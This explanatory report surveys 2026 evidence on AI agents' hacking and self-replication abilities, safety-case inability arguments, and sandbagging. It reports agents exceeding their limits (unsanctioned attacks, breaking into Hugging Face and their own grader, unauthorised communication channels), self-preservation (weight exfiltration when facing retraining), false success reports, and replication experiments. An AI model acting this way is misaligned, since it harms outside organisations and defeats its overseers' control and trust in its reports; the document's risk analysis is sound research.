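Some researchers have added a second agent to simulated networks to act as the security team. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the attacking agents were told to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and avoid leaving traces. Instead, they scanned networks and guessed passwords in ways that set off many alerts, and the defending agent detected them easily. According to the paper, this probably makes the defender look more effective than it would be against a stealthier attacker.

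In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more experiments of this kind. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), instructed to imitate one of five known state-sponsored groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one made by Alias Robotics, the security company where several of the researchers work. The defender had 30 minutes to strengthen the network before the attack began, then monitored alerts, blocked connections and locked accounts. Each experiment lasted about six hours.

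The attacker's success depended on the network. On a simulated company network, it succeeded in all ten experiments, taking over between 2 and 12 machines each time. In eight of them, it used the defender's own software for managing machines to attack. On a simulated military network, it failed in all ten experiments. It ran out of promising paths and spent the remaining time rescanning the same systems.

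These loops resemble what testers saw in 2023, but Balassone and colleagues don't establish whether Claude Opus 4.6 had forgotten its earlier scans or could not find a better approach. The defender may not have caused the failures either. In the group's earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military network completely and four hours for a company network. The new experiments gave the attacker about five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, since the attacker had stopped making progress. But every experiment included a defender, so there is no direct comparison with an undefended network over the same period.

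In the earlier study, adding a defender reduced the attacker's success rate by anywhere from nothing to 55%, so a defending agent can help but does not guarantee protection. Human security teams may do better or worse, and GPT-6 Astra would be a stronger attacker than Claude Opus 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

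Many organisations do not have such a team. According to Help Net Security, Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He based this on the security practices his agency commonly sees, and said the simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones.

### Attacks on real organisations in 2026

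OpenAI and AISI disclosed that agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models also acted against real outside organisations during security tests in 2026. These incidents show that the agents could reach live systems, but they don't provide a success rate because nobody had set them up as measurements.

Criminals have begun to use agents on a larger scale. On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an openly available program that turns an operator's instructions into tasks for several AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations. They stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Most of the ARTEX installations the FBI examined ran on Chinese models, particularly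 DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, so these attackers did not need the strongest model.

ARTEX was most effective against systems that receive little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and internal support tools. An agent that can patiently search thousands of machines can avoid a hardened target if it finds a neglected one that leads to the same network. ARTEMIS also did well at this kind of work.

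The available figures don't show how often such attacks succeed. One campaign targeted more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service, but that number refers to attempted logins, not confirmed breaches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. Amazon recorded agents attacking its decoy systems but could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Earlier agents often reported false successes, so the agents' own records are poor evidence of what they did.

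It is also unclear how much the agents' noise helps defenders. The FBI noted that ARTEX generates traffic that may well set off alerts, yet some intrusions went from first contact with the target to privileged access in less than three hours. A security team that waited until the next morning to investigate an alert would be too late, even if the agent had made no effort to hide.

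## Whether these limits are a durable barrier to dangerous autonomous behaviour

In the ARTEX attacks, people chose the targets and kept the software running. An agent acting on its own would have to do both, and keep running after someone noticed it. Safety researchers were somewhat reassured by early tests in which agents could do none of this. How reassuring those results are depends on what a failed test proves.

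### What an inability argument has to establish

A developer can set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The method comes from hazardous industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction, in the British nuclear industry, to 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case built on an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

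Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for hacking. To show that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, a developer

1. identifies the easiest ways in which the model could enable serious harm, such as helping someone with no security training to attack critical infrastructure;
2. chooses proxy tasks, which are practical to test and on which success goes along with the dangerous ability (capture-the-flag tasks, for example);
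3. sets a score on those tasks that would be cause for concern;
4. shows that the model stays below that score in tests designed to bring out its best.

Goemans and colleagues wrote the template for models that help human attackers, because in 2024 they still considered attacks by AI systems acting alone to be speculative. Applied to an autonomous agent, the argument needs four premises:

- the test tasks are easier than the dangerous behaviour;
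- the tests drew out the model's full ability;
- the model failed by a wide margin;
- the results cover the systems that people actually run.

The 2023 results of Kinniment and colleagues supported some of these premises well. Their agents failed simple tasks that any self-sufficient system would need to handle, and most of the failures weren't close. The researchers doubted that they had drawn out the models' full abilities.

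### Why harder tests make weaker arguments

Failing an easy test is stronger evidence of an agent's limits than failing a hard one. An agent that can't solve a security exercise for high-school students is very unlikely to break into a bank. But models became able to solve such exercises, so testers built harder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet that network may have been better protected than many real ones, and criminals using ARTEX did well by finding neglected systems. Sol's failure is therefore poor evidence that it could not break into a badly run company.

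The template requires developers to start with the easiest routes to harm, but this avoids the problem only if they have thought of those routes. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and that scores on separate skills may not show what the model can do by combining them. For unforeseen kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. They concede that harm could come too fast for this to work, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

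### Ability that the tests did not draw out

Agents may perform well below their potential in tests. When the possible attackers are sophisticated, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and training until further work brings little gain. Even then, a state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities.

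Agents can be capable of considerably more than they achieve in tests. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on a scaffold raised a leading model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. The token budget made an even larger difference in AISI's later estimates of cyber time horizons.

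A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By December 2025, AISI had confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations behind the strongest, could underperform subtly when told to, but it had not caught any model doing so unprompted. Training a model on successful solutions should bring out most hidden ability, but Goemans and colleagues note that this can fail if the solutions don't suit the way the model works.

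### How long a margin lasts

Conservative thresholds offer some protection against these errors, because a model that performs better than expected may still fall short of the dangerous task. The protection wears off as models improve. If a model's time horizon is M times too short for the dangerous task, and horizons double every d months, the margin lasts

t = d · log₂ M

months. A tenfold margin lasts about 3.3 doubling times. The table applies this to AISI's estimates for hacking tasks.

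| Estimate | Doubling time | A tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 27 months |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 16 months |
| Models of the past year, 2.5 million tokens | 67–91 days | 7–10 months |
| Models of the past year, 50 million tokens | 40–50 days | about 5 months |

The fastest rates are the least certain, but even at the slowest, the margin lasts little more than two years. If the tests used too small a budget, the real margin may be much smaller than the reported one. Suppose the dangerous task would take a person 20 hours, and a model has a horizon of two hours with a small budget and 14 hours with a large one. A tester who used the small budget would report a tenfold margin, but the real margin would be a factor of 1.4, which lasts about two and a half months at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

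A model that scores zero may still be close to succeeding. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview scored zero on AISI's Cooling Tower range, and a month later AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that engineers in other industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of a system's development until its retirement. For AI models, the updates would have to be frequent. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, less than two months before GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in every completed run. AISI published its results for both models only in December, so nobody had relied on Sol's failure in the meantime. But if the range had been ready when Sol came out, the negative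 result would have applied to OpenAI's strongest public model for less than two months, while the range itself had taken AISI five months to build.

Results for public models also don't cover the models that developers run internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal security tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, most of this activity came from IM1, an unreleased research prototype. A safety case for OpenAI's released models would not have covered IM1. The 2024 safety case template focuses on release decisions, although Goemans and colleagues note that developers need similar assurance earlier.

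### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication would make an agent much harder to stop, because shutting down one copy would leave the others running. AISI uses RepliBench to measure the skills involved. Its tasks cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. In one task, the agent has to pass the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

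AISI nevertheless judged these models unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require an agent to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. An agent that succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four in 13% of attempts. The 2025 models were also weakest at the later stages of setting up a copy and keeping it running.

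In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research combined several of the stages. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an openly available model, Qwen3.5-122B. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

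| Model | Released | Runs | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |

GPT-5.1 failed all 85 times, while GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of the attempts it didn't refuse. Earlier final scores did not predict this improvement, but partial progress can be more informative. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in only 6% of its runs, yet it took full control of the server in every run and usually failed afterwards, when it had to transfer the model's files. It was much closer to success than its score suggests. Refusals can also hide ability. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 attempts, and counting those as failures would lower its score to 15%.

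Context limits still mattered in this experiment. The open-weight models handed the copying to a subagent with an empty history, because the first agent might otherwise have filled its context window. Runs that failed after that handover usually failed because a context window filled up or the transfer took too long. A better scaffold might therefore raise the success rate without any improvement in the model.

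Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single data-centre processor, copied itself successfully in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it spread from its first machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, with each copy attacking the next machine. Sustained spread would be harder. In separate tests, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in about 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 16 attempts on average to produce one more copy.

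The servers were easy targets, each with a single simple weakness and no defences. The agents also knew which machine to attack, and each machine had the expensive processors the model needed. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers on the internet would probably be the main obstacle in practice. But their experiment shows how an agent that can't pass an identity check to rent a server, a task it fails on RepliBench, might break into one instead.

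Cheap household devices are far more numerous than servers of this kind. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested Anthropic's concern that small models could spread across television boxes and smart appliances. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 (a much more capable open-weight model) and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.

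*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, so the tests left out some real obstacles. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran on other hardware, so the experiments did not show self-replication at all. This is a serious objection to calling the result a demonstration of self-replication, but it matters less for the narrower claim that models can already carry out many of the steps.

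Even if small models could replicate this way, Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. Such slow growth would give defenders a chance to contain them. If the number doubled every three days, defenders could make it shrink by removing more than about 21% of the copies each day. If they removed only 10% a day, it would still double every five and a half days.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated autonomous replication "Speculative". They found two studies, one weakly for the ability and one weakly against it. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which leaves out the newer models that did best in the Palisade tests.

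### The case for a lasting barrier

Deng and colleagues give the most developed reason to expect long attacks to remain difficult. They attribute planning failures to the task rather than to any particular model. Wang, Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about long tasks in general.

Surviving independently would test these weaknesses far more severely than any cyber range, because the task never ends. If an agent had a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that shut it down, a single copy would have only a 2.5% chance of lasting a year. Unless someone trained it further, the agent would keep what it learned only in its notes and summaries. A fact with a 99% chance of being kept in each new summary would have a 37% chance of remaining after 100 of them.

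Running costs are a separate barrier. Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware costs $120–192 a day for Qwen3.5-122B and $24–48 a day for their smaller models. An agent would have to earn at least that much for each copy of itself, without losing access to its accounts. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that researchers still see getting and paying for servers as a major obstacle, partly because providers may ask for proof of identity. An agent that steals computing power avoids the bill but risks being discovered by the owner, and GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests.

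### The case against relying on it

Of these limits, poor planning has the weakest case for being a durable barrier. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy without a planned route to follow and more than doubled its predecessor's success rate in Irregular's multi-stage attacks. Agents still make planning errors, but these evidently depend largely on the model.

Memory failures often have remedies that don't require a new model. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, better instructions for writing summaries restored one model to the performance it had with its full history. The agent in the 2025 espionage campaign relied on notes kept in files. A model gains no new skill from such notes, but they can keep it from repeating a failed attack.

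Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results applied only to the agents they tested. The same is true of later negative results. Air and colleagues, for instance, neither trained their models for replication nor tuned the scaffold for any open-weight model, and they think either step could plausibly improve the results. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can take both steps long after the developer has finished testing it.

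Several copies can also make up for one another's failures. If a machine has ten plausible ways in and only one works, ten copies that each pick at random have a 65% chance that at least one finds it in the first round. If they share a record and each try a different route, one of them is certain to find it. On a defended network the other nine attempts may raise alarms, so copies that share findings still need stealth. In the July attack, the agents communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, so cooperation between copies is more than a theoretical possibility.

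Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September 2026 essay quoted by IBTimes UK that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. His prediction extrapolates a long way from an attack that gained the highest privileges on one server. No published test comes close to measuring an ability on the scale he describes.

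The argument from money and identity checks is weaker inside an AI company. According to Albeu, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in a setting already built to run powerful models. An AI company has the hardware and software in place, and an agent would need no bank account to use them, so the barrier would be the company's own security. Outside, the main barriers would be the cost of computing power and the chance that someone notices, and both seem likely to outlast the agents' problems with memory.

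### When open-weight models might catch up

Developers can monitor a closed model, restrict who uses it and withdraw it. Once they publish a model's weights, they permanently lose these options, and users can often remove its trained refusals. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities therefore matters more for an open-weight model, and it has to hold whatever users later do to the model.

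In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the strongest closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On cyber ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This suggests that open-weight models lag further behind when an agent has to sustain a long attack, although AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

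If a gap of 4 to 7 months persisted, open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the leading models of April 2026, between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6 Astra, released that September, between January and April 2027, or between March and July 2027 with the older gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large gains of April 2026.

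Results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 support the later dates. The British and American government institutes tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing attacks on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. ExploitBench tests a specialised skill, so a model could score poorly on it and still be dangerous to poorly protected networks. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

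### How earlier forecasts have fared

In early 2025, a group of AI security researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* calls this forecast "largely on point" and argues that the latest models continue a long-term trend and are not a sudden jump. The forum represents AI developers, who have some interest in presenting progress as predictable, but the forecast was specific enough to check.

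Judgements about what models could not do have proved less reliable. In December 2025, AISI wrote that the strongest models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two of them solved it.

Both records could come from the same steady improvement. A benchmark score averages many separate tasks, so it tends to rise smoothly, but a 32-stage attack succeeds only if every stage works. If an agent's reliability at each stage rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 52%. Someone who tracks only completed attacks will therefore see almost none for a long time and then a sudden increase.

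Warnings of danger should be checked as carefully as reassurances. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate in simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Amodei's period of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027. Neither deadline had passed as of early December 2026.

### Ability and inclination

A model that can replicate or attack a network will not necessarily do so. Air and colleagues distinguish a system's capability to replicate if it tries from its propensity to try. Their experiments measured only capability, because the prompt told the agents to copy the model.

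In December 2025, the UK government's announcement of AISI's trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. Other researchers had seen such behaviour under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it tried in 0.5% of trials. In another study, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure.

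The events of 2026 strengthen the case that an agent's inclination to act dangerously matters outside the laboratory. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Amodei, the agents in the July attack had also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Even without a goal of surviving or spreading, such an agent may do harm by pursuing an assigned goal through means that nobody approved.

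A person can also supply the intention, as the operators of ARTEX did. One model's good behaviour offers little protection if an attacker can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

A system that can't do the dangerous thing is safe whatever it or its user wants. Without this inability argument, a developer has to show either that safeguards would stop the system or that it would behave well even when it could do harm. Goemans and colleagues call these "control" and "trustworthiness" arguments. Evidence for them is hard to get, since a fully realistic test of whether an agent would escape could itself be dangerous. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they assessed gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. For the most dangerous properties, they doubt that responsible research could ever provide such grounds.
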